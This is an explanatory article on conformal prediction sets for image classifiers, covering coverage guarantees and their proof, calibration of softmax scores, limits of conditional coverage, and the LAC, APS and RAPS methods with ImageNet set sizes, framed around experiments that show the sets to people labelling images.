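# Conformal prediction sets: what they guarantee, and how people use them to label in-distribution and out-of-distribution images

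## What is a prediction set, and why show one to a person?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions. It replaces each single answer from an already trained model with a prediction set, which is a list of candidate answers. The designer chooses how often the lists should contain the true answer, such as 95% of the time, and the method meets that target however good or bad the model is, provided the data satisfy one condition. It grew out of work by computer scientists in the late 1990s. It has since been used in medical imaging and to estimate votes in an American presidential election, and several research groups have tried showing the sets to people labeling images.

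Suppose someone has to name the animal in a badly blurred photograph. It is a fox squirrel, but the blur leaves little more than a brown shape on a branch. A classifier, which is a model that assigns each input to a category from a fixed list, can help. It gives each category name, or label, a score between 0 and 1. The simplest way to present these scores is to show the person only the highest-scoring label and its score, such as "marmot, 41%". The screen could instead show the ten highest-scoring labels, and it would show ten whether the photograph was sharp or blurred. Researchers call both of these Top-k displays, where k is the fixed number of labels, so the first is Top-1 and the second is Top-10.

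The length of a prediction set varies from image to image. The set might contain only "fox squirrel" for a sharp photograph of the squirrel, and forty animals for the blurred one. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared the three displays and a condition with no predictions in an online experiment with 600 participants. Their sets averaged 2.6 labels in one group of easy, undistorted photographs and 90.8 in one group of hard, distorted ones.

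What the designer controls is coverage, the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. If α is the error rate that the designer will accept, the target is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a new input, Y its true label and C(X) the prediction set. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of sets should contain the true label. High coverage is easy to get on its own, since a set that holds every label on the list never misses. A useful set has to reach the target and stay short.

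*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) compares three displays for a patient who has disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary classifier returns "B". A probabilistic one returns "B, 75%", which is more helpful if the 75% is reliable. A conformal predictor returns {B, D} at a confidence level of 95%, and the doctor can order tests to tell those two apart. The 95% describes how often such sets are right across many patients. Bellotti and Zhao interpret it too strongly, as the probability that this patient has B or D. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied papers occasionally apply the long-run rate to the individual case in this way.

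A Top-10 list also has a coverage, which anyone with labelled test images can measure. For the classifier that Zhang and colleagues used, the true label was among the top ten for 97.9% of undistorted photographs, above the 95% they were aiming for with their prediction sets. So on ordinary photographs, the sets' advantage over Top-10 is in their length, not in catching the true label more often. Ten labels are far too many for a sharp photograph of a squirrel and may be too few for a blurred one, but a Top-10 list is the same length for both.

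### ImageNet and WordNet

"Fox squirrel" is a label in ImageNet, a database of photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the database contained 14,197,122 annotated images under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. Most work on classification, including the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, uses a smaller benchmark from the annual competition that the paper describes. The benchmark has 1,000 labels, and no label is a broader category that includes another, so a list with "beagle" cannot also have "dog". Each photograph has one true label.

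Any count of right answers depends on the "true label", which is the label on record. If the recorded label for a photograph of a squirrel on a park bench is "park bench", then "fox squirrel" counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues inspected their candidate images by hand and removed those with plainly wrong labels or no clear main object.

The 1,000 labels also cover the world unevenly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among them and only three labels for people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A person who can see that a blurred picture shows a dog may still have more than a hundred labels to choose from. Few people know that many breeds by name, so a list of candidates could help.

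ImageNet takes its organisation from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each concept, and links the noun concepts by the relation "is a kind of" (Miller, 1995). For example, a sugar maple is a kind of maple, which is a kind of tree, which is a kind of plant. The nouns form a hierarchy because each concept usually has only one concept directly above it.

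Zhang and colleagues let participants search a slightly trimmed version of this hierarchy, because a menu of 1,000 labels would have been unmanageable. Participants could also click a predicted label to open its branch and see neighbouring labels, so a wrong suggestion could still lead them to the right answer. The researchers used the same hierarchy to grade mistakes, by counting the steps along its branches from the chosen label to the true one. By this measure, mistaking one breed of terrier for another is a smaller error than mistaking a terrier for a teapot.

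### Why the scores can mislead

The percentages in a Top-1 or Top-10 display look like probabilities. In most image classifiers they are softmax scores. The last layer of the network produces a raw number z for each label, and the softmax function rescales these numbers so that they are positive and sum to one:

score of label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of labels. With three labels and raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Nothing in this arithmetic makes 0.67 a true frequency. Doubling the raw outputs to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the ranking alone and lifts the top score to 0.87.

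Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predictions are right. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident, while a much smaller network of an older design was nearly calibrated. The paper's main measure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 labels, the error was 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for the older one. For two large ImageNet classifiers, it was 5.5% and 6.3%.

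Training is part of the explanation. It adjusts a network to lower a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the true label. In the example above, if the top label is the true one, the penalty is 0.41 at a score of 0.67 and 0.14 at a score of 0.87. Once a network ranks the true label first on nearly all of its training images, it has little accuracy left to gain on them, but training can still lower the penalty by making the raw outputs larger. On new photographs, these larger outputs produce high scores for wrong labels as well. Guo and colleagues found that larger networks, and networks trained with fewer restraints on their weights, had worse calibration, but they did not claim that either factor caused it.

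They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number. The designer fits that number on labelled images kept out of training. Dividing 4, 2 and 0 by two gives back 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the top score from 0.87 back to 0.67 without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling reduced the error of both ImageNet classifiers to about 2%.

Some newer image classifiers do not fit this description. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three such classifiers and found them underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older model, the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. Overconfidence is therefore common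 in softmax scores but not universal, and it is fairly easy to fix when the photographs resemble those used to make the correction.

Blur is harder to deal with, because scores tuned on sharp photographs can't be relied on for blurred ones like the squirrel. Hekler and colleagues ran the same classifiers on ImageNet images with 19 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. In all the models, damage tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy. This made calibration worse in the older models, which started out overconfident, but at first improved it in the newer ones, which started out underconfident. Applying temperature scaling beforehand removed that initial underconfidence, and at the two highest levels of damage, one of the newer models, EVA, had a larger calibration error with temperature scaling than without it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021),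 an earlier comparison, had also found that after temperature scaling the error rose under shifted data for every model it covered.

The classifier in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. They describe it as well calibrated on undistorted photographs, where its top label was right 82.5% of the time. In their study, then, the distorted images are the main reason to replace softmax scores with something more reliable.

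### What "distribution-free" means

Conformal prediction still uses the softmax scores, but it does not assume they are accurate probabilities. The designer sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training and measures how low the true label's score tends to fall on them. The designer then uses this measurement to set the threshold a label must pass to enter the prediction set. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) suggest that around 500 examples make a reasonable calibration set.

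Statisticians call the method distribution-free because its guarantee does not require the data to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The term also means that the guarantee does not depend on how the model works internally, and that it holds for a calibration set of limited size. Many statistical results are exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

A bad model needs larger sets to reach the coverage target. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. Each set is then a random selection of labels, large enough to reach the target. With 1,000 labels and a target of 95%, each set contains about 950 labels, which is valid but useless. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) make the same point about numerical predictions in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, where a poor model can produce an infinitely wide interval.

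Conformal prediction is "distribution-free", but it still assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new one does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

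The blurred squirrel is thus OOD if the designer calibrated only on sharp photographs, but in-distribution if the calibration photographs had the same kind of blur, even if the classifier was never trained on blurred images. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 25,000 undistorted photographs and made their OOD images by adding heavy artificial blur, snow or frost to others. Researchers also use OOD for pictures of things that no label on the list describes, but every distorted photograph in this experiment still showed an ImageNet object, so there was always a correct label.

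### Where the method came from

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on only a few of the training examples, called support vectors. It predicted well but gave no practicable estimate of how far to trust each prediction. To provide one, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, added the new example to the training data under each of the two possible labels in turn and counted the support vectors each time. If the new example becomes a support vector under one label, and few other examples do, then it is unusual under that label. The smaller the share of examples that are support vectors under the rejected label, the higher the confidence in the other label.

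They tested this on handwritten digits from US postal data, using 800 examples to train it to tell 2s from 7s and 100 to test it. Confidence was typically between 90% and 95%. Choosing labels to maximise confidence led to five errors, while the plain support vector machine made one. They ended up keeping the support vector machine's label and attaching their confidence measure to it.

Trying out every label also works for longer lists. The labels that do not make the new example look too strange are kept, and together they form the prediction set. Angelopoulos and Bates trace the later steps. In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced a version with a separate calibration set. It does not require retraining the model for each candidate label, so it suits large neural networks. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, during work on *Algorithmic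 Learning in a Random World* (2005) by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, which became the standard reference.

### What a person might gain

Hullman and colleagues give reasons for showing prediction sets to people. A single label, even with a score beside it, can hide that several labels fit the evidence. A set shows the alternatives and focuses attention on a limited number of them. Their example is a doctor who assesses skin conditions from patients' photographs with little time for each. Without a list, the conditions the doctor thinks of may depend on which cases came in recently.

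A prediction set does not show how likely each of its labels is, so the person needs some other way to choose among them. A calibrated probability can guide a decision directly. For example, a doctor who knows the chance of melanoma can weigh it against the harm of a needless referral. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by sorting the labels in each set by the classifier's confidence, but the coverage guarantee applies to the set as a whole and not to that order. Long sets also take effort to read, which is most likely to be a burden on hard images, where the sets are longest and the person most needs help.

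The person may, however, know things that the classifier doesn't. Someone who notices the curve of a tail in the blur, or who knows which animals live where the photograph was taken, can rule out most of the forty candidates. Someone without such knowledge who picks at random from the forty labels would be right at most one time in forty, even if the true label were always among them. Coverage describes only the lists, and the person still has to choose one label from each. The remaining questions are when the coverage guarantee holds, and whether a person who must settle on one label chooses better with the set than with a simpler display or no prediction at all.

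## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and why does the guarantee hold?

Most applications, including the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, use split conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration set. It has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on one part of the labelled data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the n examples in the calibration set. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the label fits the input badly.
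3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every label on the list. The prediction set consists of all the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

Any function of an input and a label can serve as the nonconformity score. Bellotti and Zhao illustrate nonconformity with animals' heights, where a 2-metre horse is typical and a 5-metre mouse is not. For an image classifier, the simplest choice is one minus the label's softmax score, so a label with a softmax score of 0.95 has a nonconformity score of 0.05.

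Nine calibration photographs are enough to work through the procedure by hand. Suppose that the designer accepts an error rate of α = 0.2 and that the true labels of the nine photographs have these nonconformity scores, already sorted:

0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.70, 0.92.

Here (n + 1)(1 − α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest score, 0.70. A label enters the prediction set if its softmax score is at least 0.30. For a new photograph, the classifier gives "marmot" 0.41, "fox squirrel" 0.33 and "beaver" 0.12, with the remainder spread over other labels. Their nonconformity scores are 0.59, 0.67 and 0.88 respectively, so the prediction set is {marmot, fox squirrel}. If the animal is a fox squirrel, the set contains the correct label even though the classifier's top label is wrong.

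Nine calibration examples would be too few for a 95% target, because the formula gives position ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10 in a list of nine scores. The usual convention in that case is to include every label, which meets the target but gives the person no information. With a 95% target, the threshold can exclude labels only if there are at least 19 calibration examples.

### The proof

Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, starts with a case that has no inputs, only a series of numbers from one unknown distribution. This is a useful starting point for the proof because the nonconformity scores reduce the image problem to this simpler one. Nine of the numbers are known, and the tenth is the score of the new photograph's true label. We don't know the tenth number when we make the set, but we can work out how often it will exceed the threshold.

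We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the ten photographs are exchangeable, every order of the ten scores is equally likely. The new score therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of having each rank, from smallest to largest.

If the new score is among the eight smallest of the ten, at most seven calibration scores lie below it. The threshold, which is the 8th smallest calibration score, then lies above it, so the set includes the true label. If the new score ranks ninth or tenth, at least eight calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold does too, and the set misses the true label. The ten ranks are equally likely, and the set includes the true label for eight of them, so the coverage is exactly 80%.

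The same argument for n calibration examples gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than 1, the result is

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 95%, k is 951 and the coverage is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new example is ranked along with the n calibration examples.

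Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, because the set includes any label whose score equals the threshold. The lower bound therefore still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may not. For example, if a classifier gave every label the same score, every set would contain every label and the coverage would be 100%. Bellotti and Zhao note that adding a little random noise to the scores removes the ties.

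The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's accuracy or the form of the data distribution, but it does require calibration examples that were not used for training. Training fits the network to the training images, so their true labels tend to have lower nonconformity scores than the true labels of new images. A threshold computed from those scores would be too low, and the prediction sets would omit the true label too often. When the calibration data are separate, the classifier is a fixed function applied in the same way to the calibration images and the new image, so if the images are exchangeable, their scores are too.

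Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If someone shuffles ten photographs, calibrates on the first nine and tests on the last, the draws are not independent, because a photograph drawn early cannot be drawn again. They are still exchangeable, because the shuffle makes every order equally likely. If a blurred photograph always comes last, after nine sharp ones, the photographs are not exchangeable and the argument from ranks no longer applies.

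The original method, called full or transductive conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate label. It keeps a label unless the new example's score ranks among the highest, so the same proof applies, provided that the training procedure ignores the order of the examples. This method can train the model on all the labelled data, but with 1,000 labels it must refit the model 1,000 times for each new photograph.

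### Coverage with the calibration set in hand

The 80% in the example is marginal coverage, an average over the random choice of both the nine calibration photographs and the next photograph. But a designer has only one calibration set and will keep using it. If those nine photographs were unusually easy, the threshold is too low, and later prediction sets will contain the true label less than 80% of the time on average.

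*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects to the way applied work uses the marginal guarantee to justify the method. The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but an "unlucky" draw may still lead to poor coverage. The paper recommends paying more attention to a lesser-known guarantee that applies to the particular calibration set.

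The size of the problem is easy to calculate. With independent draws and no ties, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vladimir Vovk, give it as

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

and the lower brackets mean rounding down. The toy example has Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 0.8, as the proof requires, but about one calibration set in five would give a coverage below 70%.

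For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, l is 100 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. The variance of Beta(a, b) is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), which gives a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets of this size have a coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%. With 100 examples, the range would be about 84% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that around 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

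The distribution of coverage depends only on the accepted error rate and the size of the calibration set, not on the classifier or the type of image, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) emphasises. A designer can therefore choose a safety margin in advance. With 1,000 calibration scores, using roughly the 916th smallest as the threshold instead of the 901st makes the coverage at least 90% for about 95% of calibration sets, but it also makes the prediction sets slightly larger.

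Zhang and colleagues had little need for such a margin. With their 25,000 calibration photographs and a target of 95%, the range of coverage is about 94.7% to 95.3%, so luck in drawing the calibration set can't explain much of their results.

Coverage measured on a finite batch of test images varies more than this. With 100 test images and a target of 90%, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points even when the calibration set is large, so a result of 86% is not a sign of a programming error.

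### Coverage for a particular kind of image

A larger calibration set does nothing about a different gap in the guarantee. Suppose that 90% of photographs are easy and their sets contain the true label 95% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and their sets contain it only 45% of the time. The overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90.

Conformal prediction sets can meet a 90% target overall and still miss the correct label on more than half of the hard photographs. This can happen even when all the photographs are exchangeable, with easy and hard ones mixed in the same proportions in the calibration set and afterwards. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets always contain the answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

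This matters more when a person decides whether to look at the set. Someone who names the easy animals unaided and checks the set only for the hard ones would find the right answer in it 45% of the time. The 90% is the rate across all the photographs, easy and hard together.

Conditional coverage would rule such cases out. It requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x,

where the vertical bar means "given that". Under this condition the squirrel's blurred photograph would have the same protection as a sharp one. Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, put conditional validity on a short wish list for prediction sets, next to being distribution-free and working with any black-box model. Unfortunately, no useful method can have all three.

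Vovk proved a result of this kind in 2012. To see why it holds, suppose a particular photograph shows a fox squirrel, then imagine changing the image distribution only so that this photograph, and a tiny region of almost indistinguishable ones around it, show teapots. A calibration set of 1,000 images will almost certainly contain nothing from that region, so the calibration data would be the same in both cases. A distribution-free method with conditional coverage has to cover the correct label in either case, so it must include "teapot" with a probability of at least 1 − α even when the photograph shows a fox squirrel, and the same is true of every other label.

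With 1,000 labels and a conditional coverage target of 95%, the average set would therefore contain at least 950 labels, as many as random scores produce. If the answer is a number instead of a label, the expected length of the interval is infinite. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls such sets degenerate. The result applies to inputs that almost never recur exactly, such as photographs. Conditional coverage is possible when there are only a few distinct inputs and each appears often enough to calibrate on.

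In 2021, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani studied a weaker requirement than coverage for each individual input. They required coverage only within every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population. If that share is 10% and the target is 90%, one crude solution is to raise the overall target to 99%. Even if all the misses fell in one group with a tenth of the images, the sets would miss only a tenth of that group. Barber et al. found that no distribution-free method can do much better than this, so even the weaker requirement leads to very large sets.

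It is also unclear what coverage for one exact image would mean. In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, John Cherian, a statistician who works with Candès, asks what is random about an image's label once the pixels are known. If a photograph has one recorded label and the threshold is fixed, its prediction set either contains that label or doesn't. For image labelling, a more sensible goal is probably coverage for each kind of image, such as blurred photographs or photographs of dogs.

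### Guarantees for chosen groups

The impossibility results concern guarantees for every input or every large group at once. A designer who names a few groups in advance can still get a guarantee for each of them. If the groups do not overlap, calibrating each one separately is enough, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. In the example above, the hard photographs would get a higher threshold, and their sets would grow until 90% of them contained the true label. The easy photographs' sets could shrink, since 95% of them already contain the true label and only 90% need to.

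Separate calibration requires the designer to identify the relevant groups beforehand and the system to tell which group a new photograph belongs to. It also leaves fewer calibration examples for each group. If only 100 of 1,000 examples are hard, coverage on hard photographs again has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès extended this approach to overlapping groups in a paper with the same title as Candès's talk. A dim photograph of a dog belongs to both the dim photographs and the dog photographs, so calibrating each group separately would give it two thresholds. Their method instead uses the calibration scores to fit a threshold that depends on the input's features, while allowing for the new example's unknown score. The guarantee then holds within each listed group. The list can also include smooth weightings of the inputs, such as one that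 gives dimmer photographs more weight. A richer list brings the guarantee closer to conditional coverage but requires more data to keep the prediction sets small.

For groups that nobody listed, the designer cannot guarantee coverage but can check the test data for failures. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest computing the coverage separately for each group of test images and reporting the lowest. They also suggest grouping the images by the size of their prediction sets, which doesn't require knowing beforehand which groups matter. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers newer measures that were less likely to mislead in its experiments, along with free software to compute them.

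Critics of conformal prediction tend to overlook these options. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) objects to papers that dismiss the method because its simplest version guarantees only marginal coverage. She also gives an example of the opposite mistake, a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The prediction set depends on the individual patient's data, but the 95% coverage guarantee is an average across patients.

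### Why "a 95% chance" is the wrong reading

Before the photograph arrives, the next set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true label. Once we have seen the photograph and its set, {marmot, fox squirrel}, we have more information, and the chance that the animal is one of those two may be quite different from 95%.

A method can have 95% marginal coverage even if no single list has a 95% chance of containing the correct label. For example, a method could ignore the photograph and return all 1,000 labels 95% of the time and an empty list the other 5%. Its marginal coverage would be exactly 95%, but the full list would always contain the correct label and the empty list never would.

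Real prediction sets can mislead in the same way, especially short ones. A commenter on one of Hullman's posts pointed out that the guarantee does not apply separately to sets with one label. Suppose that 60% of sets have one label and are right 92% of the time, while the other 40% are longer and contain the true label 99.5% of the time. The overall coverage is 95%, but a person who is 95% confident in each one-label set is overconfident.

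People have misread confidence intervals in the same way for decades. A 95% confidence interval for the average height of a population comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true average in 95% of repeated samples. Jerzy Neyman, who invented the procedure, refused to assign a probability to a computed interval, because the true value is fixed and the interval either contains it or does not. Few users are so strict. In 2014, Hoekstra and co-authors gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about a confidence interval, and both groups endorsed more than three on average.

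If trained researchers misread confidence intervals, people who label images online will probably misread prediction sets too. A more accurate caption than "95% confident" would be "lists made this way contain the right label for about 95% of photographs like the ones we tested". This wording is clumsier, and labelers would still have to judge whether the photograph on the screen is like the ones tested.

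### Ben Recht's critique

In early 2024, the computer scientist Ben Recht published a series of blog posts arguing that guarantees of this kind are of little use for decisions. Several researchers replied, including David Stutz and Hullman. In her main reply, *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), Hullman sets out Recht's case and accepts much of it.

The two gaps described above are part of the case. People want coverage for a particular input, but the method can guarantee it only with further assumptions. They also need a very large calibration set to be confident about the coverage of the sets they actually use. Recht thinks the usual presentation confuses the probability that the algorithm is right with the probability that a given prediction is right. He adds that researchers concentrate on guarantees and neglect whether the sets are small enough to be useful.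 For instance, two data points are enough for a 95% guarantee, but with two calibration examples, the split procedure described above would meet that target only by including every label.

Recht also argues that acting on predictions changes the data. If a hospital uses a model's output to choose treatments, later patients' outcomes no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. This objection is serious in medicine but weaker in image labelling, because labelling one photograph does not change the photographs that come after it.

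Recht's last argument is that many decisions allow what he calls recourse. For example, a doctor who starts with the wrong treatment can notice and change it. In such cases, he claims, making single predictions and correcting them later leads to nearly optimal decisions, and it hardly matters whether the prediction set was correct. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a mistake does. A commenter on Hullman's post observed that in medicine, the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones. A person who must submit one final label for a photograph has no recourse.

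Hullman agrees with Recht about the limits of the guarantee but does not think they settle whether the sets are useful. Seeing several candidates could help a hurried doctor even if the stated coverage is somewhat wrong, though the extra candidates could also be distracting. Hullman thinks researchers have to find out by watching people make decisions and comparing prediction sets with simpler displays, such as a Top-k list. This seems right, since the proof does not address what a person does with the set.

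Cherian replies that the exact guarantee matters most for small calibration sets and very low error rates. In other cases, he thinks most of the benefit comes from measuring the model's errors on held-out data and choosing a good score. A designer who didn't know the theory but wanted 90% coverage from 100 held-out examples would probably use the 90th smallest score as the threshold, which gives average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The conformal formula uses the 91st, which raises the average to 90.1%. This one-point correction guarantees average coverage of at least 90%, but coverage still varies by about three points from one calibration set to another. With more calibration data, the correction shrinks faster than the variation.

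## How are prediction sets for images built, and what decides their size?

Prediction sets built with any nonconformity score meet the coverage target, but the choice of score affects how large the sets are and which images get the larger ones. Set size also depends on the classifier's accuracy and the coverage target.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the one from the nine-photograph example,

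s(x, y) = 1 − π(x, y),

where π(x, y) is the softmax score of label y for image x. A label enters the set if its softmax score reaches a cut-off, which is the same for every image. Researchers often call this method LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that it would give the shortest sets on average if the softmax scores were true probabilities. Adding a label makes a set one label longer and raises its chance of containing the true label by that label's probability. The cheapest way to reach a target is therefore to take the most probable labels from all the images, down to a single cut-off.

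This economy comes at the expense of hard images, where every label has a low probability and few reach the cut-off. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, point out that coverage on such images can be poor even if the classifier has learned the probabilities perfectly. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), starts from an ideal case. With true probabilities, one could rank an image's labels and add them from the top until they summed to 95%, and every image's set would then have at least a 95% chance of containing the true label. Real softmax scores are less reliable, so APS uses the running total as the nonconformity score and leaves it to calibration to find how high the total must go:

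s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · π(x, y).

Here ρ(x, y) is the sum of the softmax scores of all labels ranked above y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Setting u to 1 gives the plain running total.

APS has trouble with long lists of labels. An ImageNet classifier gives hundreds of labels tiny scores, and their order is mostly chance. If the true label is somewhere in this tail for 5% of the calibration images, sets with a 95% target have to reach into the tail too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, added a penalty for low-ranked labels and called the result regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS):

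s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · π(x, y) + λ · max(0, r(x, y) − k_reg).

The rank r(x, y) is 1 for the classifier's top label, 2 for the next, and so on. The first k_reg labels get no penalty, and the penalty grows by λ with each rank after that. With λ = 0, RAPS is the same as APS. Most experiments that show prediction sets to people have used RAPS.

### One image, three sets

Suppose a classifier with five classes, all animals, gives a blurred photograph softmax scores of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table shows the nonconformity scores under each method, with u = 1 for APS and RAPS, and λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2 for RAPS.

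| Label | Softmax score | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marmot | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| fox squirrel | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| beaver | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| otter | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| mink | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| *Threshold* | | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| *Labels in the set* | | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The thresholds are invented. They differ because each method calibrates its threshold on its own scores, so 0.80 for LAC and 0.96 for APS could both correspond to the same coverage target. LAC returns {marmot, fox squirrel}. APS adds beaver and otter to that set, while RAPS adds only beaver.

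The penalty raises the otter's score from 0.95 to 1.15 but the threshold only from 0.96 to 1.00, so the otter drops out of the set. The penalty never lowers a score, so the threshold cannot fall, and how far it rises depends on the calibration images. If the classifier nearly always ranks the true label first or second, few calibration scores include a penalty, so the threshold barely moves and low-ranked labels drop out. If the true label is often ranked lower, the threshold rises more and some of those labels stay in the set.

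### Random tie-breaks and empty sets

The random number u compensates for the jumps in the running total. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an image for which k labels would have 91% coverage and k − 1 labels 89%. Choosing between the two lengths at random gives exactly 90%. In the five-animal example, drawing u at random lowers the scores, so the threshold also falls, say, to 0.90. The otter's APS score is then 0.85 + 0.10u, and the otter enters the set when u is at most 0.5. The set for the same photograph is therefore equally likely to have three or four labels.

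The random draw changes the set by at most one label, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider it of little practical importance. It may not be needed, since Boman (2026) shows in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that calibration adjusts the threshold to keep the guarantee for any fixed value of u. In Boman's tests, APS consistently gave smaller sets with a small fixed u than with a random one.

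Some versions of these methods can return an empty set, for different reasons. Suppose the classifier gives "marmot" a softmax score of 0.97 for a sharp photograph. With u = 1, the label's APS score is also 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.96, so the set is empty even though the classifier is almost certain. With random u and a threshold of 0.90, the set would be empty about 7% of the time. LAC returns an empty set when no label reaches the cut-off, which tends to happen when the classifier is uncertain. In the example the cut-off is a softmax score of 0.20, so an image with ten labels at 0.10 each would get an empty set. A person who saw an empty set would need to know which method produced it to tell whether the classifier was almost certain or very uncertain.

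Every empty set misses the true label, so with a 95% target no more than about one set in twenty can be empty. Empty sets become common when the designer accepts more errors than the classifier makes by itself. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either filling each empty set with an ordinary classifier's top label or lowering the cut-offs step by step until every image has at least one label. Neither method can reduce coverage. A version of APS that keeps adding labels until their total probability reaches the threshold also avoids empty sets.

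### Set sizes on ImageNet

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on nine ImageNet classifiers. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated on 20,000 photographs and tested on 20,000 others. One of the classifiers, ResNet-152, ranked the true label first for 78.3% of photographs. With a target coverage of 90%, its APS sets averaged 10.4 labels and its RAPS sets 2.11, both with 90.0% coverage. Adding labels until the softmax scores summed to 0.90, without conformal calibration, gave sets that averaged 9.78 labels, with 89.5% coverage. APS and RAPS differed most on Inception, where APS sets averaged 89.1 labels and RAPS sets 5.32.

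Fixed-length (Top-k) lists were shorter on average than APS sets. For ResNet-152, lists of two or three labels, averaging 2.63, were enough for 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that RAPS, with a strong penalty and a suitable k_reg, never gives a longer set than the shortest Top-k list that meets the target on the calibration images. APS has no such guarantee. LAC gave the shortest sets, averaging 1.76 labels.

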